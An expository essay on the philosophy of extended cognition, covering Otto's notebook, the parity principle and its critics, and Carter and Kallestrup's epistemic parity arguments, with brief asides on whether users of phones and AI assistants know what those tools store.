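# Extended cognition with AI tools: whether people know what their tools store

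## Background on Otto's notebook and thinking with tools

Philosophers of mind and theorists of knowledge both ask whether a person who relies on a tool already knows what it holds before looking. People credit one another with knowing many things they are not thinking about at the moment. A woman who is asleep, for example, still knows her mother's name. But if she keeps her mother's new address in her phone and always checks it before setting out, it is much less clear whether she knows the address while the phone is in her bag or only knows how to find it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using paper notebooks as the example, but it now also applies to search engines and AI assistants, whose users did not write what they find there.

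Most of the discussion goes back to *The extended mind*, a short article by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). They argued, using a story about a museum, that some of a person's beliefs can lie partly outside the body.

### Otto and Inga

Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears of the same exhibition, he opens the notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there too.

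Inga plainly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him that memory plays for her. It is there when he needs it, and it guides what he does. They also describe Twin Otto, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks to 51st Street. On their account, he and Otto have different beliefs even though they are physically identical from the skin inwards.

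An obvious reply is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe the address itself when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and says it is the most common response. He answers that Inga could be described in the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody describes her like that, because she uses her memory without thinking about it. After long habit, Otto uses the notebook just as unthinkingly, so the extra step makes the explanation longer without making it better. How well this answer works depends on how habitual the use is. Someone who pauses to decide between a phone and a street map does have a belief about the phone, so the two-step description seems right for that person.

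### The parity principle and its limits

The argument rests on what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that if part of the world works as a process we would readily count as thinking "were it done in the head", then it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers's first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape with a button or imagine it turned. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who put a quarter turn at about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination. Players used the button partly to find out whether a shape would fit. Most people would call the turning thinking if a brain implant did it, so by the parity principle, turning the shape with the button counts as thinking too.

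Under the parity principle, being outside the head does not disqualify a process from counting as thinking. The principle does not explain what makes a process thinking in the first place, and Clark accepts that readers must use their own intuitions about whether the same process would count if it happened inside the head. The epistemic parity principle, a companion rule for knowledge, also depends on intuition in this way.

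Under the parity principle alone, too many things might also count as part of the mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (Smart, 2017) quotes Clark's remark that nobody knows all the facts in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* merely by paying for it and storing it in the garage. Clark and Chalmers therefore identified the features that make Otto's case persuasive, which are called the trust-and-glue conditions.

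One reason to count the notebook as part of Otto's memory is that he uses it constantly. When it is relevant to a question, he rarely acts without consulting it, and he does not say "I don't know" until he has looked. A diary that its owner often forgets to open is less plausibly part of the owner's memory.

Otto must also be able to reach the information easily, which requires having the notebook in most situations where he needs it. Occasional gaps, such as when he showers or cannot read it in the dark, matter no more than the fact that Inga sleeps. Smart observes that phones complicate this condition. A notebook contains its entries, but a phone without a connection may contain nothing its owner relies on, so the condition should concern access to the information rather than possession of the device.

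Another criterion is automatic endorsement. Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook without weighing it up, about as readily as other people accept a clear memory. Clark thought that looking things up on Google from a mobile device would fail this criterion, but that judgement depends on users' habits, which can change. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose criticism Clark discusses, argued that it makes sense to be wary of notebooks and databases because they sit in a public space where other people can tamper with them or plant falsehoods. Clark replied that people do not treat everything they perceive so cautiously.

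The last condition, past endorsement, requires that Otto consciously accepted the information at some earlier time and that the entry is there because he did. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about it, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing, and Clark's later list leaves it out. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, illustrates why the omission matters with the example of someone who has a telephone and access to directory assistance. The service is always there, it is easy to reach, and the caller believes whatever number the operator gives. On the first three conditions, this person already has a true belief about the number of every listed subscriber, which is absurd. Requiring past endorsement avoids this result, but conscious acceptance takes place inside the body, so the condition brings back the boundary that was supposed not to matter.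 An AI assistant is more like the directory than the notebook here, since its user has usually never seen, let alone accepted, most of what it might supply.

### A tool in use or a part of the mind

Extended cognition is a claim about processes. In Tetris, for example, rotating a shape on the screen is part of working out where it fits. The extended mind is a stronger claim about states such as beliefs, which Otto has even when he isn't using his notebook. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge this when they move from Tetris to Otto, because the Tetris example is compatible with the view that the brain alone determines what someone believes.

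Rupert defends a rival to both, the hypothesis of embedded cognition. On this view, thinking depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on props outside the body, but the props remain tools. His example is a man who wants to speak to a friend in a room with no other people or animals in it. The man doesn't need a detailed inner picture of the room, because he can look for the one thing that moves. He relies on the room, but nobody would conclude that it was part of his mind. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018), supporters of the extended mind count some of the surroundings as literal parts of the mind, and supporters of embedded cognition do not.

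The embedded and extended views agree about nearly everything Otto does, but disagree about what he knows before he reads his notebook. On the embedded view, he knows where to find the address and learns it when he reads it, while on the extended view he may have known it all along. Rupert thinks that when both views explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the more conservative one, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to move the boundary of the mind.

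### Causal connection and being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the case for counting tools as part of the mind rests on a mistake. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they parody Clark's view by saying that a pencil thought two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a causal connection to a thinker, however close, does not make an object part of the thinking. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, for example, but are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that an object is part of a process because it is connected to it.

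Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, also propose a positive test, which is that thinking must involve content that does not derive from convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, whereas a brain state has its meaning without any such agreement. They allow that thinking could happen outside the skull but deny that anyone has made the case that it does.

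Clark agrees that a notebook on its own does not think, but he points out that a single neuron does not either, and that in both cases the question is what the item contributes to a larger system. He challenges the test of content by imagining Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them back later. The words have their meaning by convention, yet nobody would hesitate to count that store as part of a Martian's mind. Adams and Aizawa respond that they never required every part of a cognitive process to have underived content, only that some of it must. That concession weakens the test as an objection to Otto's case, since looking something up involves plenty of activity in his brain. But it leaves the closed notebook more open to objection, because one might insist that Inga's stored memory always has underived content while the entry on the unread page never does. Clark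 admits that this question is harder, and it is the one that matters for what Otto believes before he looks.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the alleged fallacy, and for Otto they seem to be right. Clark and Chalmers get from "Otto is connected to the notebook" to "the notebook is part of his mind" through a further premise, that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. One can reject that premise, but using it is not a logical error. (Their earlier remarks on coupled systems, where they list causal connections and then declare the whole system cognitive, come closer to the fallacy.) Zed Adams and Maher think we still lack an account of when thinking spreads across a closely connected system. They propose that the system as a whole has to take responsibility for its meaningful activity.

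### Memory in fine and coarse detail

If role is what counts, someone has to say how much detail goes into describing the role. Rupert builds a dilemma out of this.

If memory is described in as much detail as psychologists use, what Otto has is not memory, because his notebook lacks some specific features of human memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn the names of married couples and are then told that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the new pairs more slowly than the first ones because the old pairs interfere. A person who writes both lists in a notepad doesn't have this problem. In another experiment, by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people had to remember pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Those who made up their own sentence linking the words did better than those who read a ready-made one. A notebook doesn't produce this effect, since a written sentence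 is equally legible whoever thought of it.

Suppose instead that we define memory broadly, as any store from which a person can get information. Otto's notebook then counts as memory, and so does a library for the man who lives in it. Rupert doubts that such a broad category explains anything. Whether the man answers a question correctly depends on how he looks for the answer, and saying that he has access to it leaves this out.

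Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa, who had raised a similar point about the regularities of human memory, also applies here. His claim is about how information guides reasoning and action once it is retrieved, not about whether the notebook works like a brain. He gives the example of a witness to a car accident. A clever experimenter can distort the witness's memory of the car's colour, but cannot distort a written note in the same way. A witness who remembers the colour and one who reads it may therefore give different answers, but the retrieved colour plays the same part in what each says and concludes. Clark adds that many researchers for years pictured human memory as a static store of text, and nobody inferred that humans do not think.

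This is a fair defence of the coarse description when the aim is to explain why Otto turned up on 53rd Street, since everyday talk of belief works at that level and ignores learning curves. But the defence does little to show that psychologists need a category covering both brains and notebooks, and on that point Rupert has the stronger case. He allows that human memory may consist of several different systems, but points to evidence that they have a good deal in common. For instance, the psychologist John Anderson observed that power functions, a family of mathematical curves, fit much of the data on remembering and forgetting from many kinds of experiment. Rupert sees little reason to assume that external stores share such regularities.

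### From belief to knowledge

Even if Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks, he may not know it. Twin Otto uses and trusts his notebook just as much, but his belief is false. When Clark and Chalmers call Otto's access to the notebook reliable, they mean that he can consult it when he needs it, and a notebook can be always available yet full of errors. Clark makes a claim about knowledge as well as belief when he discusses the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos. He says that these could add to the man's long-term knowledge. The trust-and-glue conditions alone cannot show that, and a few terms from the theory of knowledge help to explain what else is needed.

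A dispositional belief is one that a person has stored but is not currently thinking about. Someone absorbed in a film still believes that her car is in the street behind the cinema, and will walk there afterwards without having to work out where it is. Inga has this kind of belief about the museum, and so does Otto if Clark and Chalmers are right.

A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. A man who is asked whether a grand piano would fit in his kitchen sink will say no at once, but very likely he had never considered it and had no answer stored in his memory. Similarly, a caller to directory assistance will believe whatever number he hears, but he has no belief about the number until he hears it.

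In the theory of knowledge, a way of forming beliefs is reliable if it mostly produces true ones. Reading a good thermometer is a reliable way to find out how cold it is outside, unlike guessing from the look of the sky.

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Suppose a station clock, accurate for years, stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and a traveller who glances at it forms a true belief about the time. Reading station clocks is generally reliable, but her belief is not safe, because she would have been wrong had she looked five minutes later. Most philosophers would say that she does not know what time it is. Some also think knowledge requires reaching the truth largely through one's own cognitive ability.

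A defeater is information or a fact that takes away a person's justification or knowledge. For example, a customer might read on a door that a shop opens at nine, then hear from a neighbour that the hours have changed. The customer no longer has good reason to believe the sign, even if the neighbour is mistaken. Similarly, if a nurse tells Otto that somebody has been altering his notebook, he loses his reason to trust the entry about the museum, even if nobody touched that page.

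## Thought experiments on epistemic parity

Someone could accept everything that Clark and Chalmers claim about Otto's thinking and still refuse to credit him with knowledge. They would say that the notebook is part of the process by which Otto remembers, but that he does not know where the museum is, although he would know if the same information were in his brain. The parity principle allows this view because it only concerns what counts as thinking. In *Extended Cognition and Epistemic Luck* (2013), J. Adam Carter argued that supporters of extended cognition need a second principle to exclude it. Clark calls a bias against non-biological parts of the mind "bioprejudice", and Carter worries that people can give up this bias when they judge what belongs to a mind but keep it when they judge what someone knows.

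Carter and Kallestrup, in *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory* (2016), use two variations on Inga's case to illustrate why the bias seems unreasonable. In one, her biological memory is in a vat that she carries around, where it does the same job as before. In the other, it stays in her head, but a silicon chip has taken over part of its work. Hardly anyone would say that she had stopped remembering in either case, so neither location nor material seems to matter. Otto's notebook combines the two changes. These examples make it harder to object to the notebook just for being made of paper and outside the head. They don't answer an objection to how it works, because the notebook, unlike the vat and the chip, doesn't preserve the way Inga's memory works.

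### The principle and how to apply it

Carter proposes the epistemic parity principle. Suppose someone comes to believe something through a process that runs partly outside the head. If we would have "no hesitation" in ascribing knowledge to that person if the process went on inside the head, then the person knows it. Carter and Kallestrup use nearly the same wording.

This principle gives a sufficient condition for knowledge. Anyone who accepts it and denies that Otto knows something must also deny that we would readily ascribe that knowledge in the matching inner case. But if the person in the inner case lacks knowledge, nothing follows about Otto. Carter sometimes describes the principle more strongly, as the claim that moving a process out of the head never affects knowledge. That version would let us infer ignorance as well as knowledge.

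The principle needs careful wording because whether we credit people with knowledge depends on how much we have heard. We might say that a colleague knows the door code, then find out that it changed yesterday. The principle is plausible only if we judge the inner case knowing all the relevant facts. Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, add the qualification "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal). They also mention a version by Carter and Duncan Pritchard that replaces knowledge with a warrant for the belief, which new information could take away.

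To apply the principle, one has to build a counterpart case, in which something in the head does the tool's job and everything else relevant to knowledge stays the same. (Carter's own term is an "analogue" case.) For Otto's trip to the museum, the steps are:

1. Pick one belief and one occasion. Having read his notebook, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.
2. Work out what job the tool does. The notebook keeps information that Otto accepted earlier and returns it when he needs it.
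3. Replace the tool with something in the head that does this job, which here is an ordinary memory.
4. Keep whatever bears on knowledge as it was, including whether the belief is true, how accurately the store keeps what goes into it, how easily things could have gone wrong, and what reasons for doubt there are. Other details can change. For instance, the person in the inner case need not have Alzheimer's disease.
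5. Ask whether we would readily say that this person knows.

If we imagine Otto's lookup happening inside his head, his case becomes the same as Inga's. She plainly knows the address once she has recalled it, so Otto knows it once he has read it. Even supporters of embedded cognition would agree with that. The more interesting conclusion, that Otto knew the address while the notebook was closed, also requires the premise that the entry was already a dispositional belief. We can use the epistemic parity principle to show that a belief counts as knowledge, but not that Otto had the belief.

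### The tampered notebook

It is often hard to decide which features bear on knowledge, and Carter's main example shows why the choice matters. A prankster steals Otto's notebook and shifts all of his appointments for the day by an hour, except a doctor's appointment at noon, which the prankster overlooks. Otto later checks the notebook and reads the correct time for the doctor's appointment. Carter thinks that Otto's belief is true but that he does not know when his appointment is. An update to an AI assistant can also change what its user relies on without the user noticing, though not out of malice.

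He compares Otto with Jimmy, who is driving through the countryside and wants to teach his son the word "barn". Jimmy points to a real barn, but it is the only real one in the area, and the others are facades that look exactly the same to him. Because Jimmy could just as easily have pointed to a facade, most epistemologists conclude that he does not know he is looking at a barn.

Some kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge. The Swedes were lucky to beat a Russian army ten times the size of theirs at Narva in 1700, but we can know that they won. A detective who happens to find a murderer's confession note is lucky to have the evidence, but once he has read it he knows what the murderer was planning. Pritchard calls the kind of luck that prevents knowledge veritic luck. A belief is true by veritic luck, and therefore not safe, if it is true but would be false in nearly all similar situations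 in which the person formed it in the same way.

Veritic luck can come from the surroundings, as with Jimmy, whose eyesight works perfectly and who is looking at a real barn. It can also intervene between the person and the fact. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man mistakes a sheep-shaped rock in a field for a sheep, and he is right that the field contains a sheep only because a real one is hidden behind the rock. Carter classes Otto with Jimmy because Otto reads a correct entry correctly, and the problem is in everything around the entry.

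In the counterpart case, Carter imagines a man with a normal memory who has forgotten the times of his other appointments today and believes they are earlier than they are. But he clearly remembers that he is seeing the doctor at noon. Carter holds that this man knows when to see the doctor, even though he could have got this time wrong too.

To support that verdict, Carter adds the case of Phineas, a railway worker who slips and comes within an inch of putting an iron rod through his frontal lobe. If the rod had gone in, he would have thought his doctor's appointment was an hour earlier than it is. The accident only makes him a bit angrier, and he gets up remembering the right time. He still knows when the appointment is, even though he came close to having a false belief about it.

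If the forgetful man is Otto's counterpart and knows the time, then by the epistemic parity principle Otto knows it too. But Otto's situation looks just like Jimmy's, so it seems we have to give up either the principle or the standard view of luck.

Carter argues that a hidden defeater is present in both cases or in neither, because whatever made the forgetful man forget the other times could have made him forget this one. This is a reply to the possible objection that only Otto's case contains a hidden defeater, namely the tampering.

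This reply is too quick, because it matters why the other memories failed. If the man paid attention when he made the doctor's appointment and was half asleep when he made the others, he surely knows when to see the doctor. But if a joker slipped him a drug that scrambles memories of the day's appointments, and this one survived by chance, he would remember the noon appointment just as clearly, yet it is much less obvious that he would know when it was. The drugged man is more like Otto, and if we hesitate to say that he knows, the epistemic parity principle does not imply that Otto knows. The case of Phineas does not help here, because the rod never damaged his memory for appointments. He is like an Otto whose notebook the joker tried and failed to steal, and few people would deny that this Otto knows the time.

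### What counts as the same way of forming a belief

Carter finds a related conflict without using the epistemic principle. Whether a belief is safe depends on what counts as forming it in the same way, so we have to decide what to hold fixed when we imagine similar situations. Carter says theorists always hold fixed at least the person's cognitive process and physical and mental condition.

If the notebook is not part of Otto's cognitive process, we hold fixed only that he looks in his notebook. In many similar situations the joker also changes the doctor's appointment, and Otto turns up an hour early. His belief is then unsafe, as the standard view requires. But if the notebook is part of his process, we hold it fixed too, along with its correct entry. Otto would then go wrong only in unusual circumstances, for example if strange lighting made him misread the page. His belief now seems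 safe, so the usual explanation of why he lacks knowledge no longer applies.

Holding fixed the real barn that Jimmy points to would make his belief safe in the same way. But Carter notes that Otto has a lasting two-way connection with his notebook and Jimmy has none with the barn, so supporters of extended cognition have a reason to hold the notebook fixed but not the barn.

However, holding the entry itself fixed is hard to defend, even for someone who regards the notebook as part of Otto's mind. Suppose he had forgotten to ask the doctor's receptionist for the time, tossed a coin between eleven and noon, and written down noon, which happened to be right. His belief would be true in every similar situation in which he reads that same entry, so his lucky guess would count as safe. So would a lucky guess that somebody had memorised. A better test would hold fixed the store and the way it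 takes in and keeps information, but let its contents vary as they easily might have. The Otto with the tampered notebook fails this test, and so does the man with the scrambled memory. The test respects parity because it applies equally to stores inside and outside the head.

### The ways out that Carter considers

The conflict would disappear if Otto knew the time of his appointment. Carter doubts that anyone can find a relevant difference between Otto and Jimmy, so anyone who says Otto knows would probably have to say that Jimmy knows too. The philosopher Ernest Sosa partly agrees. He distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only that a belief is correct because of the believer's competence, from reflective knowledge, which also requires the believer to recognise that competence or take it for granted. On Sosa's account, Jimmy can have animal knowledge that he is looking at a barn.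 Carter objects that this solution only helps people who accept the distinction.

Another way to defend Jimmy is to survey non-philosophers. In a 2012 survey by David Colaço, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, people distinguished less sharply between barn-facade cases and ordinary ones than epistemologists' consensus would suggest, and older people were less willing than younger people to ascribe knowledge. Carter thinks it unclear what such surveys mean for the theory of knowledge and does not want a solution that depends on them. But he can't easily set them aside, because his own principle depends on what "we" would say without hesitation, and it gives no agreed result if readers disagree about a counterpart case.

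Otto's belief would still be safe even if we counted the joker as part of Otto's cognitive process to account for the danger of tampering. We would then have to hold fixed the actual joker, who overlooked the doctor's appointment. There is also no reason to include the joker, since he performs none of the functions for Otto that memory performs for Inga.

Perhaps, instead, the forgetful man is the wrong counterpart for Otto. Carter considers another man, who remembers seeing a note on the kitchen table about an appointment at noon and concludes that he is seeing the doctor then. The note was about lunch the next day, but his doctor's appointment happens to be at noon too. This man clearly lacks knowledge, so if he were Otto's counterpart, the conflict would disappear. Carter rejects the comparison because this man has misunderstood his evidence, like the man who mistook a rock for a sheep,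 whereas Otto has not misunderstood anything. Carter is right about this example, but it doesn't follow that the forgetful man is the only alternative, because the man with the scrambled memory hasn't misunderstood anything either.

Carter asks theorists of luck for a more exact account of what to hold fixed, and supporters of extended cognition for an explanation of where a person ends and the surroundings begin, without concluding that either side is mistaken. On the second point he quotes Chalmers, who admits that it is natural to think the world affects the mind through perception and the mind affects the world through action. Otto has to perceive and act to use his notebook, since he reads it and writes in it, while Inga does nothing like this to use her memory. That gives a principled reason for leaving the notebook outside Otto's mind, one that doesn't depend on what the notebook is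 made of.

### Whether Otto remembers

If Otto's notebook functions as his memory, he should know the address by remembering it. A defender of Otto must therefore show more than that he ends up knowing the address, since people also gain knowledge by reading things for the first time. Carter and Kallestrup test whether he remembers it against five conditions from the philosopher Sven Bernecker, all necessary for remembering a fact. The person must represent the fact now and must have represented something at an earlier time. The present content must be true and must be the same as the earlier content or similar enough. The present representation must also have a suitable causal connection to the earlier one. This last condition rules out relearning, as when someone forgets a fact completely and later reads it in a book.

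It is hard to say which causal connections are suitable. It is not enough that the person would not represent the fact now if they had never represented it before, as C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher showed with an example. A man sees a car accident and describes it to a friend, and then a blow to the head permanently erases his memory of it. When the friend repeats the description, the man seems to recall the accident. He would not have this experience if he had never seen the accident, but he has relearned what happened rather than remembered it.

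We could exclude this case by requiring the whole causal chain to stay inside the body, but that would exclude Otto by definition. Bernecker rejects the requirement for a separate reason. Parts of a brain could conceivably store information while detached, and if someone then reattached them, the person would still remember. Bernecker instead requires a lasting memory trace, or an unbroken series of them, between the earlier representation and the present one. A trace here is a dispositional belief. The accident witness has no such belief after the blow to his head, so the question is whether Otto's notebook entry is one.

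Two more characters illustrate this. Memo once knew the names of everyone in his primary school class, but he decided that keeping them in his head was too much trouble and bought a yearbook. When he happens to read the names in it years later, he does not remember them. Joggo has forgotten the four digits of his computer password. When the helpdesk tells him that they are 1245, he recognises them at once, and he does remember. Both men receive the complete answer from outside, but only Joggo still had a belief for the prompt to revive.

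Otto looks more like Memo. He doesn't have Joggo's feeling of recognition when he reads an entry, and it is hard to see how the notebook could revive a belief that his brain no longer holds. Carter and Kallestrup compare his case to a puzzle about causation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking let the hiker keep walking, yet it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking, because boulders normally stop people. Similarly, Otto needs the notebook only because his memory retains so little. Poor storage normally prevents recall, so it seems odd to say that what Otto first stored in his brain causes him to recall the address later.

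Carter and Kallestrup answer that we should compare Otto with Inga, not with Memo or Joggo. The objections assume that Otto's only memory is the failing one in his brain. If the notebook is his memory, he retrieves the belief by reading it, and there is no other memory for it to prompt. The entry is the trace that connects what he once learned with what he now thinks. Bernecker objects that Otto would not need to consult his notebook if he had known its contents all along. Carter and Kallestrup reply, much as Clark did to the Otto 2-step, that the same could be said of Inga and her memory.

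This reply shows that the comparison with Memo is circular, but so is the comparison with Inga. Whether Otto's entry is a memory trace depends on whether it is a dispositional belief, which is what the two sides disagree about. Carter and Kallestrup therefore argue separately that if Otto believes an entry only while thinking about it, his knowledge comes and goes with his attention, and when he is asleep he knows nothing that is in the notebook. They find this incredible, but a supporter of embedded cognition could accept it. When a woman looks up the same bus time every morning, we say she can never remember it, and we don't find it strange that she learns it again each day.

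Their other argument is that lasting knowledge explains what people do. Suppose someone with handwriting like Otto's has mistakenly written in Otto's notebook that the museum is on 52nd Street. Otto infers from this entry that the museum is in Midtown Manhattan. His belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the entry is false. When he discovers that the museum isn't on 52nd Street, he stops looking in Midtown. If he had known that it was in Midtown, he would have kept searching there. This is a reason to care whether Otto has knowledge or merely a true belief. It is a weaker reason to locate the knowledge in a closed notebook, since Otto could have formed the belief about Midtown when he read the entry and kept it in mind during the walk.

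Even if Otto remembers, he may not deserve enough credit for his correct belief to satisfy the ability condition. Carter and Kallestrup respond with another principle, Credit Parity, under which a correct belief is as creditable to an extended ability as it would be to the matching biological one.

### Whether Otto can vouch for his notebook

In *Extended circularity*, Carter and Kallestrup raise a problem for the view that they had defended. They begin with the philosopher Keith Lehrer's character TrueTemp, who has a device in his head that regularly gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He does not know the device is there, and most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. Yet he meets the trust-and-glue conditions on Clark's later list, since the device is always available and easy to use, and he accepts its results automatically. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that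 he lacks knowledge because he has never recognised the device as reliable. They therefore add the condition that the person must endorse the resource's reliability.

The person's endorsement must also come from a reliable source. If TrueTemp decides that he has a reliable sense of temperature because he read it in a fortune cookie, he is no closer to knowing the temperature than before.

If Otto relies on his biological memory to judge that the notebook is reliable, he is using an unreliable source. He could instead write "this notebook is reliable" in the notebook and read it when he needs reassurance, but then he has to trust the notebook in order to learn that it is trustworthy. Carter and Kallestrup compare this to a book about Rome that contains a passage vouching for all the book's claims. The passage gives readers no extra reason to believe the rest. Otto's endorsement of the notebook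 must therefore also avoid circularity, and he seems to have no way of giving one that does.

Otto might try to establish the notebook's track record by writing down things he believes and checking later that the entries are still correct. But to check, he would have to remember what he originally wrote. If he compares one entry with another, he is relying on the notebook again.

A friend with an excellent memory could tell Otto that his notebook is reliable. This would work for a moment, but Otto would soon forget it unless he wrote it down, and he would then be relying on the notebook for evidence of its own reliability. Carter and Kallestrup also argue that reliable testimony is not always enough. If somebody told TrueTemp about his device, he would have good reason to doubt it, because he has never heard of anyone with such an ability. They conclude that the endorsement must also be rational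 from the person's own point of view. Otto would need to weigh his friend's claim against his other beliefs, which again requires a working memory.

The philosopher Michael Bergmann thinks some circular reasoning is harmless: a track-record argument cannot settle a doubt about whether a source is reliable, but someone who had no such doubt may still use it. Carter and Kallestrup consider an Otto who doubts nothing but has not yet formed any opinion about his notebook. To accept the individual successes in the track record, he would already have to accept that the notebook is reliable, so the argument could not move him from having no opinion to knowing that it is.

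These steps seem right if we accept that Otto must endorse his notebook at all, but the case for that requirement is weak. We don't expect Inga to check her biological memory before she relies on it, and if we did, young children would know very little. Epistemic parity rules out demanding an endorsement from Otto but not from Inga. Carter and Kallestrup see this difficulty, and one reply they sketch is to drop the requirement when an external resource replaces a natural ability that people normally have. But Otto's notebook is such a replacement, so this reply would remove the puzzle in the case that produced it. The requirement would still apply to people who add a device to a healthy memory, but they can use that memory to check the device without circular reasoning.

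A reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* (2018) similarly argues that circularity is a problem for most theories of knowledge and may be no worse for extended ones. Carter and Kallestrup claim only that supporters of extended cognition need to answer the puzzle, not that it refutes their view.

In *Extended Entitlement*, Carter and Pritchard offer a possible answer. Biological memory seems to be a basic source of knowledge, meaning that people can rely on it without first showing that it is reliable. A notebook does not seem to be basic, because a reader normally needs some reason to trust it. Carter and Pritchard argue that this difference disappears once the notebook is properly integrated into Otto's thinking, and that he is then entitled to rely on his entries in the same way that other people are entitled to rely on their memories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article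 *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that an entitlement is a warrant that a person need not understand or even be able to recognise. If Otto has one, he does not have to vouch for his notebook before he can know what is in it. But if integration requires him to endorse the notebook as reliable, the circularity returns, because he must again vouch for it first.

### When there is no clear counterpart

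The epistemic parity principle works best when everyone agrees about the matching case inside the head. For a tool that does something no part of a brain does, there may be no such case to agree on. Suppose that Otto's neighbours can all write in his notebook and that he can't tell their entries from his own. The nearest inner case is a man whose neighbours can plant memories in his head. We have no settled way of describing what such a man knows, and most of us would at least hesitate to say. The principle then doesn't settle whether Otto knows what is in his notebook. Since it gives only a sufficient condition for knowledge, our hesitation doesn't show that he lacks it.

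Parity alone also cannot establish that Inga should set the standard. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, defends a version of the original parity principle and accepts that Otto's notebook plays much the same role as Inga's memory. She concludes that the mind consists only of current thoughts and experiences, and that dispositional beliefs are not mental states, whether they are in a notebook or a brain. This treats Otto and Inga equally. The epistemic parity principle avoids her conclusion only because it starts from our everyday confidence that Inga knows things she isn't thinking about.

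Some supporters of extended cognition do not rely on a tool's likeness to the brain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on *extended cognition* describes "second-wave" arguments, on which brains, bodies and surroundings are so closely intertwined in certain tasks that they count as a single system. Such an argument could apply to a tool that resembles nothing in the head, but it would show at most that the tool is part of someone's thinking. The epistemic parity principle could not then show that the person knows what the tool stores, because there would be no comparable inner case to judge.

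We could compare the user of an AI assistant that composes answers on request with Inga recalling an address, with someone who works out the answer on the spot, or with TrueTemp, who has accurate beliefs without knowing where they come from. Inga knew the answer beforehand, the person working it out knows it only at the end, and TrueTemp doesn't know it even though his belief is accurate. To choose between these comparisons, we first need a view about what the user has stored and what the user must understand about the answer's source.

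## Theories of when stored information is the user's knowledge

When a tool stores information, its user may already know it before looking it up, may come to know it only by looking it up, or may have access to it without ever knowing it. Philosophers have reasons for each view. A number in a phone's contact list is a simple case for testing these views before considering AI assistants.

### A phone number and three answers

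Two years ago a receptionist told Nadia her dentist's phone number. Nadia typed it into her phone and has called it several times since, but she has never learned it by heart. At breakfast, while her phone is in her coat in the hall, her husband asks whether she knows the number.

One answer is that Nadia already knows the dentist's number stored in her phone. She accepted the number when she entered it, she carries the phone everywhere, and she acts on its contents without hesitation. If her husband asks her to ring the dentist at lunchtime, she agrees at once and doesn't plan to find out the number first, just as if she had memorised it. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, explains that this answer depends on whether the phone is part of her cognitive system. If it is, she knows the number itself, even though it is stored outside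 her brain. If the phone merely supports her thinking, she knows only how to find the number. Wheeler generally favours the extended view, but he offers this as a conditional that both sides can accept.

Another answer is that Nadia comes to know the number when she reads it off the screen. Her phone is then like a thermometer. Someone who relies on a thermometer doesn't know that it is four degrees outside until they look at it, even if it is accurate and close by. This answer helps explain why looking something up can surprise us. If Nadia vaguely thought the number ended in 27 and the screen shows 72, it seems natural to say that she has learned something.

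It also gives sensible results for large stores of information. In *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, Carter and Kallestrup describe Telo, who keeps a phone book in his desk drawer. They then imagine that he carries it everywhere and believes each entry without hesitation. They still find it implausible that he has beliefs about all its numbers. Like the caller to directory assistance, he has only a disposition to believe each number when he reads it.

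The remaining answer is that Nadia has access to the number but doesn't know it. The best support for this is how people really use contact lists. Nadia taps the word "Dentist" and the phone dials, so she gets everything she wanted from the number without reading the digits. Unless the stored entry was already her belief, she never has a belief about them. On a stricter version of this answer, even people who read and believe stored information don't know it, because getting it right was not their own achievement. That seems wrong about Nadia, who surely knows the number while she is reading it out to her husband. It is more plausible for a student who copies an answer from a hidden card.

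### The ability condition

Keith Lehrer's TrueTemp case helps explain why someone might want knowledge to be an achievement. TrueTemp has an implanted thermometer that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there. The simplest reliabilist theory equates knowledge with true belief from a reliable process, so it implies that he knows the temperature. Carter and Kallestrup report a near-consensus that he does not.

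The usual explanation is that TrueTemp fails the ability condition, which requires a person to reach a known truth to a significant degree through their own cognitive ability. His accuracy comes entirely from the implant. If a surgeon swapped it for one that was always ten degrees off, TrueTemp would have no skill to help him get the temperature right.

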